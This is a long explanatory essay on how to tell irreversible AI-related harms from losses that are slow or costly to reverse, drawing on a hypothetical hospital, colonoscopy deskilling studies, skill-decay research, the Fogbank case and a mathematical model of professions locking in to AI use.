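# Irreversible or only costly to reverse: what claims about lasting AI harms mean

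## What makes a harm irreversible, and three conditions mistaken for it

An irreversible harm is a loss that nobody can later make good. The idea matters in law and policy because people will usually pay more to prevent a permanent loss than a temporary one. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on environment and development, governments agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay where they face "serious or irreversible damage". Writers on artificial intelligence now use the word to describe doctors losing skills because software does the work, firms becoming unable to leave an AI supplier easily, the internet filling with machine-written text, and values that powerful systems might fix in place.

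People could reverse some of these losses by going back to the old way of working. Reversing others would take money or many people acting together, and a few would be permanent. We can tell them apart by removing the cause and seeing what happens to the lost function.

A loss is *slow to rebuild* if the function comes back once the cause has gone or practice resumes, but takes months, years or decades to do so. The obstacle is a *switching cost* if a user can return to the old arrangement by paying for the move, mostly once. *Hysteresis*, a term from physics, means that removing the cause does not bring the function back. Recovery begins only when someone pushes conditions back past the point at which the damage started, or rebuilds the lost capacity directly. Iron, for example, stays magnetised after the magnetic field has gone, and demagnetising it takes heat or a field in the opposite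 direction. All three conditions are *costly to reverse*, meaning that restoration is possible but takes money, time or coordination. A loss is *irreversible* when no available effort restores the function within the stated period, for the stated people. The literature also uses *lock-in* for a state that persists because leaving it is costly or impossible, so a writer who uses the term still has to specify which of the two applies.

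### One hospital, four outcomes

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI tool to draft readings of its chest scans. Radiologists check and sign the drafts. After five years, the hospital withdraws the tool.

Suppose the only damage is to skill. In the first month without the tool's drafts, the radiologists miss more small tumours than they did before they started using it. They keep reading scans and checking each other's work, and after eight months their accuracy is back where it was. Their skill was slow to rebuild, but ordinary practice restored it.

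Suppose instead that the staff keep their skills, but the hospital has let the licence on its old viewing system lapse, and five years of scans are stored in the supplier's own file format. The hospital pays $400,000 for the conversion and a new licence, and three weeks later the department works as it did before. This is a switching cost, because the old system still exists and the hospital only has to pay to return to it.

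Hysteresis means that restoring a state takes more than maintaining it did. Before the tool came, seven senior radiologists at the hospital trained new ones, and the trainees read the routine scans, which gave the seniors time to teach. Three trainers can keep the programme going as long as it has trainees. Then the tool takes over the routine scans, the hospital stops replacing seniors who retire, and the programme closes when only two trainers remain. Withdrawing the tool does not reopen it. Hiring enough seniors to bring the number to four does not reopen it either, even though three used to be enough, because without trainees the seniors must read every routine scan themselves. The hospital needs six before anyone has time to teach a new class. Once that class arrives, the programme can sustain itself again, even if the number of trainers later falls to three.

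*A Theory of Economic Policy Lock-in and Lock-out via Hysterisis* (Palley, 2016) describes the same pattern in political regimes. When political sentiment rises past an upper threshold, policy switches to a new regime, and the old regime returns only if sentiment falls below a second, lower threshold. Between the two thresholds, the regime in force depends on what happened earlier. The hospital's thresholds are three trainers and six, so with four or five the programme may be open or closed, depending on where it started. Palley also described a one-sided case, which he called irrevocable lock-in, with a threshold for switching on and none for switching off. Irreversibility differs from hysteresis in lacking that second threshold. He cautioned that the thresholds are an illustrative metaphor in economic policy, whereas physical chemists can measure theirs. The hospital's managers, like economists,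 can't measure their thresholds in advance, and would probably not know that reopening the programme took six trainers until they had hired the sixth.

Finally, the loss of the original scans is irreversible. To save storage, the tool kept compressed versions of old scans and deleted the originals, and the hospital had no backup. No payment, practice or hiring can restore the detail lost in compression. A new scan shows the patient's lungs as they are now, but the doctors wanted to see them as they were in the year a shadow first appeared.

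Reviving the closed training programme would also have cost money, since it meant hiring six trainers, but it differed from a switching cost because there was no programme left to go back to. The old viewing software was for sale throughout, while half the effort needed to revive the programme would have achieved nothing. Switching costs and hysteresis can also reinforce each other. Palley describes companies that build plants abroad while an overvalued exchange rate makes home production expensive. When the rate comes down, they do not return because they have already sunk money into the foreign plants. Each firm faces a switching cost, and the national economy, having lost its manufacturing, shows hysteresis.

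One withdrawal could easily produce all four outcomes at once. The question of whether the hospital's use of AI is reversible would then need separate answers for the skill, the software, the training programme and the scans.

### What a claim of irreversibility has to specify

Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defined reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore the functional performance of a system. He treated it as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. The degree depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the action, and how well something else can replace what was lost. These variables don't identify who suffers the loss. A claim that a harm is irreversible therefore needs to specify the period, who is harmed, the cost of reversal,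 and whether the identical thing must be restored or only its function.

Whether a harm counts as irreversible can depend solely on the period allowed for recovery. The radiologists' accuracy, for example, does not recover within a month but does within a year. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) reprints two definitions that set this period differently, both from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The IPCC's fifth assessment called a change irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the damage took to occur. Its sixth compares recovery time with "the time scale of interest" instead. A skill that faded over five years and came back in eight months is reversible under the older definition, but under the newer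 one the answer depends on whether the period of interest is a few months or a decade.

Both IPCC definitions count only recovery through natural processes. They suit ice sheets but would fit social and technical losses poorly. No natural process renews a software licence, so under them an unpaid $400,000 bill would count as irreversible damage.

Anyone claiming that a harm is irreversible also needs to specify for whom, because reversibility depends on what the people affected can do. A large hospital chain could lend six trainers from another site next week, while a rural hospital might fail to recruit them in ten years, leaving its patients without the programme for that time. Palley gives the euro as a national example. He argued that Greece cannot leave because its debts are in euros and would become harder to repay as soon as a new Greek currency fell in value. Germany could leave because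 a new German currency would rise, making any euro debts easier to repay. One loss can also weaken a party's ability to reverse the next, as when a hospital uses up its reserves on file conversion and has less money for hiring.

In *Reversal Costs*, Mielniczuk and Pi (2016) named the cost of undoing a decision and argued that it is in the background of all decision-making. Verbruggen adds that the cost of revoking a decision depends on time. The hospital, for example, stores more scans in the supplier's format each year, so a conversion that costs $400,000 after five years may cost far more after fifteen. A claim about the cost of reversal is therefore incomplete unless it says when the reversal would happen.

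Whether anything can replace the deleted scans depends on the last detail, identity or function. If the doctors only need to know whether the shadow has grown, a written report with measurements may serve almost as well, and the function partly survives. If a court wants the original image, or a researcher wants to measure something nobody thought of measuring at the time, no substitute will do. For Verbruggen, how well one thing replaces another depends on how much weight people give to strict identity and how much to performance.

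### How often researchers say what they mean

Buhr and colleagues examined how often researchers define irreversibility and give it a timescale in natural-science research on environmental change caused by people. They started from 14,705 database records, screened the full text of 996 papers and kept 91, published between 1997 and 2023, in which irreversibility or reversibility played a substantive part. Of those 91, 74.7% gave no definition, although more than half used the concept as a key criterion of the research. About 55% tied it to a scale of decades, centuries or millennia, and almost a fifth gave no timescale or an unclear one.

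"Irreversible" has two senses. In the relative sense, a change cannot be reversed on some scale that matters to people, though it may reverse beyond that scale. In the categorical sense, the change can never be reversed, as with extinction. Readers cannot tell from the word alone which sense an author means.

Even papers that define "irreversible" often describe a related condition instead. Buhr and colleagues quote Lenton's 2014 definition, which describes hysteresis, where a system fails to recover after the pressure on it drops back below the tipping point, and a larger reduction is necessary. In 2022, Kim and colleagues offered a "soft definition" that covers a climate that might still return to its old state given enough time, so it includes losses that are merely slow to rebuild. In 2021, Rosier and colleagues followed earlier studies in using "irreversible" for one kind of change,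 and then had to use "permanently irreversible" for a stronger kind.

Rosier and colleagues also noted that, without prior knowledge of a system, researchers generally cannot tell whether it has crossed a tipping point unless they reverse the pressure and watch for hysteresis. The hospital's managers face the same difficulty. If nothing has improved six months after the withdrawal, the skill may be about to return, the training programme may need only two more trainers to reopen, or the loss may be permanent. The remove-the-cause test gives a clear answer only if the managers run it for long enough and also try other remedies.

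Scientists often use "irreversible" mainly as a warning. Buhr and colleagues looked briefly at another 319 papers that used the word only in passing. Of these, 65.3% did not specify what they meant by it, and 38.1% contained a warning. The review excluded research on combined social and ecological systems, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how loosely people write about AI. They do show that even careful scientists, in a field with mathematical models of tipping points, often leave the word undefined.

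### Sunstein's two conceptions

A sceptic could object that no definition can make the word "irreversible" useful, because everything is irreversible. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) grants the premise in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, because time is linear. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon, he can never spend those same hours working. Any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, so whether it counts as irreversible depends on the description.

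He responds that people who worry about irreversibility mean a large change for the worse that is permanent or nearly so. Permanence alone is not enough, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but too minor to call for special precautions. Stating which function was lost also answers the sceptic. A hospital can never get back the afternoon when a tired radiologist misread a scan, but a claim about lost skill concerns the ability to read scans well, which the hospital can regain.

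Sunstein then separates two concerns that the word "irreversible" combines. One comes from economics and concerns *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. If a decision cannot be undone and better information is coming, it can make sense to pay now to keep the choice open. Economists who use this idea often call an investment irreversible when the investor cannot recover the money, which is a much weaker condition than permanent loss. An office computer is partly irreversible in this sense because it resells for less than it cost. So are the fees the hospital paid for its AI tool, whether or not every clinical function returns. Manson (2007) found the word ambiguous and distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of it.

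The other concern comes from environmental ethics. When people mourn an extinct species of tiger, they mean that it was unlike anything else and that no sum of money is equivalent to it, as well as that the loss is large and would be expensive to compensate. Sunstein argues that such goods are qualitatively distinctive, but that this does not make them infinitely valuable. He thinks option value fits climate change best and distinctiveness fits extinction best. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) also applies both ideas to public health and medical practice. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) adds that a loss may be irreparable because what people can do about it is not enough, and that outsiders may never know whether it is enough.

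Neither conception replaces the test, which is whether a loss can be undone. They explain why it matters if it can't. Option value is a matter of degree, since a very high switching cost is also a reason to hesitate before committing. Distinctiveness matters only when people care about having the original itself. A good report would serve as well as most of the hospital's deleted scans, so nobody will miss them. But if the hospital had deleted the last recording of a dead patient's voice, the family would probably not accept a convincing imitation as the original restored.

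### "Practically irreversible" change in writing on AI

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) make irreversibility central to a definition of transformative AI, meaning AI with very large effects on society. They suggest that all transformative technologies bring "practically irreversible" change in the course of human life. Following Verbruggen, they call a change irreversible if its effects last long, revoking it is impossible or extremely costly, and it creates, destroys or impairs something without a functional equivalent. They add "practically" because it is hard to be sure that a change is irreversible in theory. As a working rule, they count a change as practically irreversible if, by the time it has occurred, no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it.

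That rule is better than most because it includes a party, a date and a level of effort. But its examples, which include electricity, nuclear weapons and the QWERTY keyboard, cause problems.

They write that removing electricity would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. Still, a country could physically switch off its grid. People lived without electric power two centuries ago, and their descendants could presumably relearn how, though only over a long time and with terrible losses. Nuclear weapons come closer to true irreversibility, because governments can dismantle warheads but nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build them. The keyboard is a much weaker case. One typist can learn another layout, but QWERTY persists because employers, manufacturers and other typists have all settled on it. Palley, who also uses it as a textbook case of lock-in, says a significantly more efficient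 technology could dislodge it, although the barrier is very high. So one phrase covers a change that would be ruinous to reverse, knowledge that nobody can erase, and a coordination problem.

The paper's claims about AI itself are similarly imprecise. It says that widespread AI surveillance could irreversibly change policing, privacy and the power of states. But it does not address whether, if a later government took down the cameras, people would begin to speak freely again within a year or only after somebody had rebuilt the newspapers and parties that the surveillance had destroyed. The answer would matter to anyone deciding what to protect in the meantime.

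Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted to sort technologies by the size of their effect on society, and for that purpose a change that nobody will in fact undo is as good as permanent. They also treat the label as provisional. Their highest category, radically transformative AI, includes systems that might reverse trends previously thought practically irreversible. Buhr and colleagues similarly note that some developers of "de-extinction" technology claim they can overcome extinction. A judgement of irreversibility always assumes some set of available means, and those means can change. The phrase "practically irreversible" causes harm when a reader takes it out of a classification scheme to justify a costly precaution, because the case for the precaution depends on which of the underlying conditions holds.

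### Acts, effects and the harm done in between

Verbruggen speaks of the revocability of an action and the reversibility of a system's performance, and one can hold without the other. The clearest case in AI is the publication of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Publication is irrevocable in practice, because once a developer posts the file, strangers copy it to their own machines. The developer can take down the download page or change the licence, but neither step retrieves a copy, and a licence restrains only people who obey it.

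Releasing a model's weights is irrevocable, but the resulting harm isn't necessarily irreversible, or even large. Suppose the model is good at finding flaws in hospital software. In the first year, attackers use it to break in. Meanwhile, the software's maintainers use the same model to find and fix the flaws. By the third year, anyone using the old weights finds little of use, so the effect of the release has faded even though every copy still exists and the release can't be undone.

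Users may also attach new tools to old weights and get more out of them than the developer saw at release. Help with making a dangerous pathogen might not become outdated as quickly, because human bodies can't be updated the way software can. Claims about released weights should therefore separate whether the weights can be recalled from how much lasting harm they cause. Almost certainly, nobody can recall them. The lasting harm depends on what the model makes possible, whether other tools already offered the same help, and how fast defenders adapt.

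A revocable act can have irreversible effects. A company can switch off a medical chatbot within minutes, but that won't bring back a patient who has already died after taking its bad advice.

The last confusion is between a condition and the harms it causes while it lasts. Sunstein's example is air pollution. A city may clean its air, but if the pollution killed 200 people a year until then, those deaths cannot be undone. Buhr and colleagues make a similar point about ice sheets, whose loss may be reversible over geological time, though species that die out in the meantime will not return. It is a mistake to call the whole episode reversible, which treats those species as dispensable, or to call it all irreversible, which may persuade people to stop repairing what they can. Buhr and colleagues warn against the second reading because local restoration can often achieve at least partial recovery.

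The hospital radiologists' skill took eight months to return fully. Suppose that at first they missed two more treatable tumours a month than before, and that this excess fell steadily to zero over the eight months. They would have missed about eight additional cancers, and the harm is irreversible for the patients whom later treatment could not save. The loss of skill was still reversible, and if retraining had cut the recovery to four months, there would have been about four additional missed cancers instead of eight. Someone who concluded from the deaths that the lost skill was itself irreversible might see no point in paying for that retraining.

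## Skills lost by people who rely on AI

The hypothetical radiologists' eight-month recovery time was invented, and nobody has measured a real one. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now analyze the camera's video and mark anything that resembles an adenoma. Several groups have studied how doctors who use this software perform without it.

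### Colonoscopy with the software off

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. From then on, the centres used AI on randomly chosen days. The main comparison covered 795 unassisted colonoscopies from roughly three months before the change and 648 from the three months after, all by the same 19 doctors. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

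Before the AI software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. After its introduction, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients when working without it. The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true effect could be slight or severe. In both periods, they found about six advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per hundred examinations.

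Lost skill is only one possible explanation for the lower detection rate. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer growths. He also asked whether doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, or whether they had only changed their habits.

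The size of the fall also varied. The five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the fourteen men from 25.2% to 22.4%. The two centres with the best initial records fell furthest, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good quarter to be followed by a more ordinary one.

Budzyń and colleagues also found that on days when the software was running, the doctors detected adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced. They infer that earlier trials may have overstated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unassisted work had already declined. But something about early 2022 may have lowered detection in all examinations, with or without the software. The team adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for how busy the doctors were.

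The journal printed several replies that December. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who trust software to spot growths may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They recommended scheduled practice with the software off and separate records of performance with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried that trainees might never develop the search patterns of a good examiner.

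In their response, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called the study hypothesis-generating and said that better trials must determine whether the effect is real. They also described the decline as following AI "withdrawal", which is misleading because the centres were still using the software on other days. Since nobody in the study had given it up, the results cannot show whether the doctors would recover if they stopped using it.

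*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, and finally after its removal. The trial measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, that share was 28.3% before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but adjusting for differences between individual doctors almost eliminated the gap between the first and last figures. Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced.

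Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be a temporary effect that disappears some time after doctors stop using the software. Their results are consistent with that idea but don't test it. All the examinations in the middle phase used the software, so nobody knows whether the doctors' unassisted skill had declined by then, or how long any recovery took. The samples are also small. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

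*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in unassisted detection over three years at a Japanese hospital that put the software in half its examination rooms. Pedersen and colleagues caution that the experience doctors gain in three years could hide a loss of skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish study.

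No published study appears to have recorded a fall in doctors' unassisted performance and then followed the same doctors after they stopped using the tool. If the decline in Polish colonoscopy is real, the lost skill is probably slow to rebuild, though "slow" may mean only weeks. That classification rests on general research on forgetting, since recovery has not yet been measured in colonoscopy.

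### Skills that people never learned

A doctor who has lost a skill and a trainee who never learned it may get the same score on a test, but the trainee needs to be taught, which takes longer than the practice the doctor needs. Most of the randomised trials of AI and skill concern failure to learn a skill, although people often cite them as evidence that AI causes people to lose skills they already have.

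The best-known experiment took place in a large Turkish high school. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The study covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students with the chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without it, then scored 17% worse on an exam taken without AI. A third group used a version that gave hints but not answers. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, this group solved 127% more practice problems than students who had practised without AI and did about as well as them on the test.

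These students missed some mathematics that their classmates learned, but they lost none that they already knew, and they can still learn what they missed. At worst, a student who took in nothing could repeat all four sessions, which would take six hours. A student who works this way for an entire school career may have far more to make up. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a longer period on a commercial mathematics platform, the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and links generative AI to less study time and less knowledge gained. It had no random assignment, so its evidence is weaker than the Turkish trial's.

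Adults at work show a similar gap. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to build two features with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on debugging questions, as InfoQ (2026) reports. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. Programmers need to debug when the assistant writes faulty code, so the gap was widest in the skill most useful for supervising the tool.

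How people used the assistant seems to matter a good deal. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that people who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest in this trial. But participants chose whether to delegate, and those who did may have been less interested in learning Trio to begin with.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a skill that people already have. In the first experiment, adults solved twelve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then three more on their own. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three, against 74% for the rest. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve, and weak participants could stay in the AI group by copying answers. In a second experiment, the researchers screened everyone beforehand without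 AI, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%).

Most of the remaining difference came from people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The test began minutes after the AI was removed, and the comparison group had just worked through eleven similar problems unaided. Some of the gap could therefore come from missing that warm-up, or from irritation at losing the AI, and might disappear by the next day. A trial by Barcaui, which Liu and colleagues cite, is more troubling because undergraduates showed a lasting deficit after coursework with AI.

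Other recent experiments found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), less educated participants did slightly better in a follow-up exercise if they had used AI in the main task, and more educated ones did about the same either way. That test, too, came immediately afterwards. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that earlier AI help gave people no reliable advantage when they later played a game alone, except among those who had often explained their reasoning to the AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found better results among doctors who had learned colonoscopy with detection software, though they studied only six doctors.

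Nobody has yet taken the group that learned less in these trials, given it the practice it missed, and timed how long it took to catch up. Until someone does, the safest assumption is that catching up takes about as long as learning the skill would have taken in the first place. That is a lot of practice for colonoscopy, where a study cited by Pedersen and colleagues set the threshold for adequate detection at 325 procedures on men and 539 on women.

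An untrained cohort can therefore still be trained, though slowly, as long as teachers and training places exist. Without them, ordinary practice is no longer enough, as at the hospital whose training programme closed. The outlook can be worse for an individual, since a 45-year-old with a mortgage may be able to learn a trade but never have the three years it takes.

### How quickly trained people recover

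Psychologists measured skill loss long before AI assistants existed. In a 1998 review, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur and colleagues found that performance dropped by more than one standard deviation, on average, after a year or more without practice. It dropped less on physical tasks than on mental ones.

Relearning a skill is usually much faster than learning it the first time. *Factors in the Retention and Relearning of Perceptual-Motor Skill* (Fleishman and Parker, 1962) showed this with a task that resembled flying an aircraft by instruments. People who had not touched the controls for up to two years had lost very little skill, and a short practice session restored it. People forget procedures more easily. In *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills* (1971), Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people in a flight simulator and retested them after four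 months. The trainees could still control the aircraft reasonably well but had forgotten many of the procedural steps.

Airline pilots are the closest parallel to doctors with detection software, since they are experts who spend most of their working time supervising a machine. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports on 16 pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator while its automation was switched off in stages. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots who actively followed the flight while the automation was flying seemed to retain these skills better.

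But manual skills can decline too. A 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, *Flying the Needles*, found that long-haul crews, who make few landings, flew manual approaches less precisely than short-haul crews. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite it as evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' handling. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, cites work showing that automated flight planning degrades the mental skills it replaces.

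If doctors resemble pilots, an endoscopist would still be able to steer the instrument but would search with less discipline. Levartovsky and Kopylov point to an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on, as if they were waiting for it to mark something. Their search habits could return to normal within a few sessions. Knowledge of rare conditions would probably take longer to recover, because a doctor may wait months for the next case to practise on.

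Trained people who lose a skill by relying on AI can regain it slowly, and perhaps not very slowly if the skill was well practised. This is less certain after a long gap, because the laboratory studies covered only months or a couple of years. Nobody has tested a surgeon or a pilot after fifteen years of letting a machine do the difficult part.

### When the last practitioners have left

A retired expert can come back and refresh a skill, but once all of an institution's experts have gone, no one there remembers the skill. The standard example is Fogbank, the code name of a classified material in several American nuclear warheads. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until 1989, then closed the production line. About a decade later the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, set out to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on US Navy submarines, and needed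 more Fogbank.

The National Nuclear Security Administration could not make any Fogbank, a material it needed to refurbish ageing warheads. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left, according to a March 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The nuclear agency built a new facility and also looked into a substitute material. The auditors attributed $69 million in cost overruns and a delay of at least a year to the trouble with Fogbank. Production succeeded in about 2008, some eight years after planning for the refurbishment began.

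Missing paperwork was only part of the problem. "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained" (2009), an article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, describes how engineers reconstructed the old process but still made a product that failed its quality requirements. The finished material depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients, which a modern purification step was removing. The original workers had made good Fogbank for years without knowing that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records of what they knew would not have mentioned its importance.

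This is hysteresis. Closing the line had caused the loss, but a new order for Fogbank, and even a new building, did not bring the ability back. The agency had to rebuild it through research that was unnecessary while the old line was running. Keeping a few people at work on small batches would presumably have cost far less. The US government could reverse the loss over a decade, but no available effort would have reversed it in time for the Navy to get the warheads on the original schedule, so over that shorter period the loss was irreversible for the Navy.

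Fogbank is only one case, and in some ways a favourable one, because the government had a strong reason to persist, plenty of money and a clear standard for the finished product. The $69 million covers only the overrun, not the full cost of restoring production. A rural hospital that had lost its last radiologist who could read scans without AI would have a much smaller budget. But it would have an advantage the Fogbank engineers lacked, because radiologists elsewhere could still teach, and trainees could check their answers against old scans with known outcomes. The hospital would be much worse off if every other hospital had stopped training people at about the same time.

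### Patients harmed before the skill returns

Someone could fairly object that this classification reassures doctors but not their patients. The skill may come back while the harm to some patients is permanent, as with the cancers missed by the hypothetical radiologists. The Polish figures give a rough idea of how many patients a slow recovery of skill could affect.

Suppose a clinic does 100 colonoscopies a week and its doctors' adenoma detection rate has fallen by six percentage points, as in the Polish estimate taken at face value. The clinic withdraws its software, and the doctors improve steadily until they are back to normal. If recovery takes eight weeks, they examine 800 patients with an average shortfall of three points, and miss adenomas they would once have found in about 24 people. If it takes 32 weeks, the number is about 96.

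Far fewer than 24 or 96 people would suffer lasting harm. Most adenomas never become cancer, a later examination may catch those that would, and the Polish doctors found advanced adenomas as often as before. A fair count would also include the patients who benefit while the software is running, such as those examined by the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, who found more polyps with it.

The objection is strongest where the damage comes quickly and people get no second chance. A student who fails an entrance exam because a chatbot did their practice problems can learn the mathematics over the summer, but the university may already have given the place to someone else.

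## Whether a population would return to working without AI

In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the researchers decided when the doctors stopped using the software, but most people who use AI at work decide for themselves. They will regain a lost skill only if they choose to practise it, and that choice depends partly on their colleagues, because people tend to copy whoever seems to be doing well. Nobody has yet watched a whole profession adopt AI and then give it up, so most research on the question uses mathematical models. In several models from 2026, a population keeps using AI after the advantage that led people to adopt it has disappeared.

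### Experts who adopt AI and holdouts who give up

Lambiotte, of Oxford University's Mathematical Institute, models a large population who all do the same job, either with AI or without it. Each person has a skill, *s*, between 0 and 1, which measures the quality of the work they could do without AI. Someone working without AI earns *s*, so a full expert earns 1. Someone working with AI earns *b*, the benefit of the tool, whatever their skill.

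Skill changes over time according to two equations:

- without AI: d*s*/d*t* = *r*(1 − *s*)
- with AI: d*s*/d*t* = −*ks*

Practice closes the gap to full skill at the relearning rate *r*, and reliance on AI reduces the remaining skill at the erosion rate *k*. Both rates are 0.2 by default, and the unit of time is the average interval between reconsiderations of how to work. Lambiotte takes that interval to be about a week as an illustration. Someone who starts with no skill and practises without a break then reaches a skill level of 0.18 after one week, 0.63 after five and 0.86 after ten.

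Each time a person reconsiders how they work, they look at a randomly chosen colleague. If the two work differently, the person switches to the colleague's way with probability ½ + 0.4 × (the colleague's earnings − their own). Copying is partly random, so an expert who earns 1 and meets an AI user earning 0.6 still switches about a third of the time. It is also short-sighted, because someone who gives up AI after seeing a skilled colleague do well earns only what their own remaining skill is worth.

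Suppose first that everyone is an expert and one person tries AI. That person earns *b* while everyone else earns 1, so AI spreads only if *b* is greater than 1.

Suppose everyone has used AI for so long that nobody has any skill, and one person stops using it. Lambiotte calls this person a holdout. The holdout earns almost nothing at first and improves with practice, but keeps meeting colleagues who use AI and may copy one of them at any time. Each colleague the holdout converts also starts with no skill. The population returns to working without AI only if each holdout, on average, converts more than one colleague before giving up, which happens when the holdout's average skill while holding out is greater than *b*.

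A rough calculation treats each act of copying as a coin toss. Holdouts then give up at a rate of 0.5 a week, or after two weeks on average. Their average skill over that time is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. Lambiotte's full calculation gives 0.32, because the least skilled holdouts tend to give up first. When he simulated 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users, the chance of a return vanished as *b* rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

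When *b* is between 0.32 and 1, both states persist. At *b* = 0.6, a population of experts keeps working without the AI tool and earns 1 per person, while a population without skill keeps using it and earns 0.6 per person. Anyone in the second population who practised for about four and a half weeks would earn more than the tool provides, but people seldom keep practising that long.

Doubling the relearning rate to 0.4 raises the return threshold to about 0.49, because holdouts gain more skill before they give up. The erosion rate affects neither threshold, because experts have not used AI and so have lost no skill, while people who have relied on it for years have none left, however quickly they lost it.

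In a mixed population, the rate at which skills erode affects how many people must use AI before the population tips towards it. At *b* = 0.6, once skills have settled, that threshold is 59%. Halving the erosion rate raises it to 71%, and doubling the rate lowers it to 48%. When skills erode faster, people who have just stopped using AI are less skilled, so working without it looks worse to anyone who might copy them.

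While skills are still changing, the share of people using AI is a poor predictor of whether a population will return to working without it. Lambiotte simulated populations that all began with 70% of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. Some returned to independent work and others ended with everyone using AI, depending on who held the skill. Skill held by people working without AI favoured a return about three times as strongly as the same amount held by AI users, because AI users' skill kept eroding until they switched to independent work. A professional body that surveyed only how many members used AI and their average skill could miss how that skill was divided between the two groups.

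### A temporary advantage with lasting effects

In the version described so far, people change how they work only by copying someone. Once everyone uses AI, there is nobody working without it to copy, so the population would keep using the tool even if it became worthless. Lambiotte removes this artificial feature by letting people occasionally choose a way of working at random. He calls this exploration, and it represents newcomers, curiosity, or days when the tool is unavailable.

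If people sometimes choose at random, the range in which both states persist narrows, because a change no longer has to start with one person. The range shrinks from 0.32–1 to 0.40–0.91 if they choose at random 0.5% of the times they reconsider, and to 0.48–0.82 if they do so 2% of the time.

Lambiotte then tested a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices. He started with a population that mostly worked without AI at *b* = 0.6, raised *b* to 1.2 for a while, and then returned it to 0.6. With 2% exploration, none of the 20 simulated populations was still mostly using AI after a 15-week boost, but six were after a 16-week boost and all 20 were after a 17-week boost. By then so many people had lost so much skill that working alone yielded less than 0.6. *b* would have to fall below 0.48 to bring them back to working without AI, although 0.6 had originally been low enough to keep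 them from adopting it.

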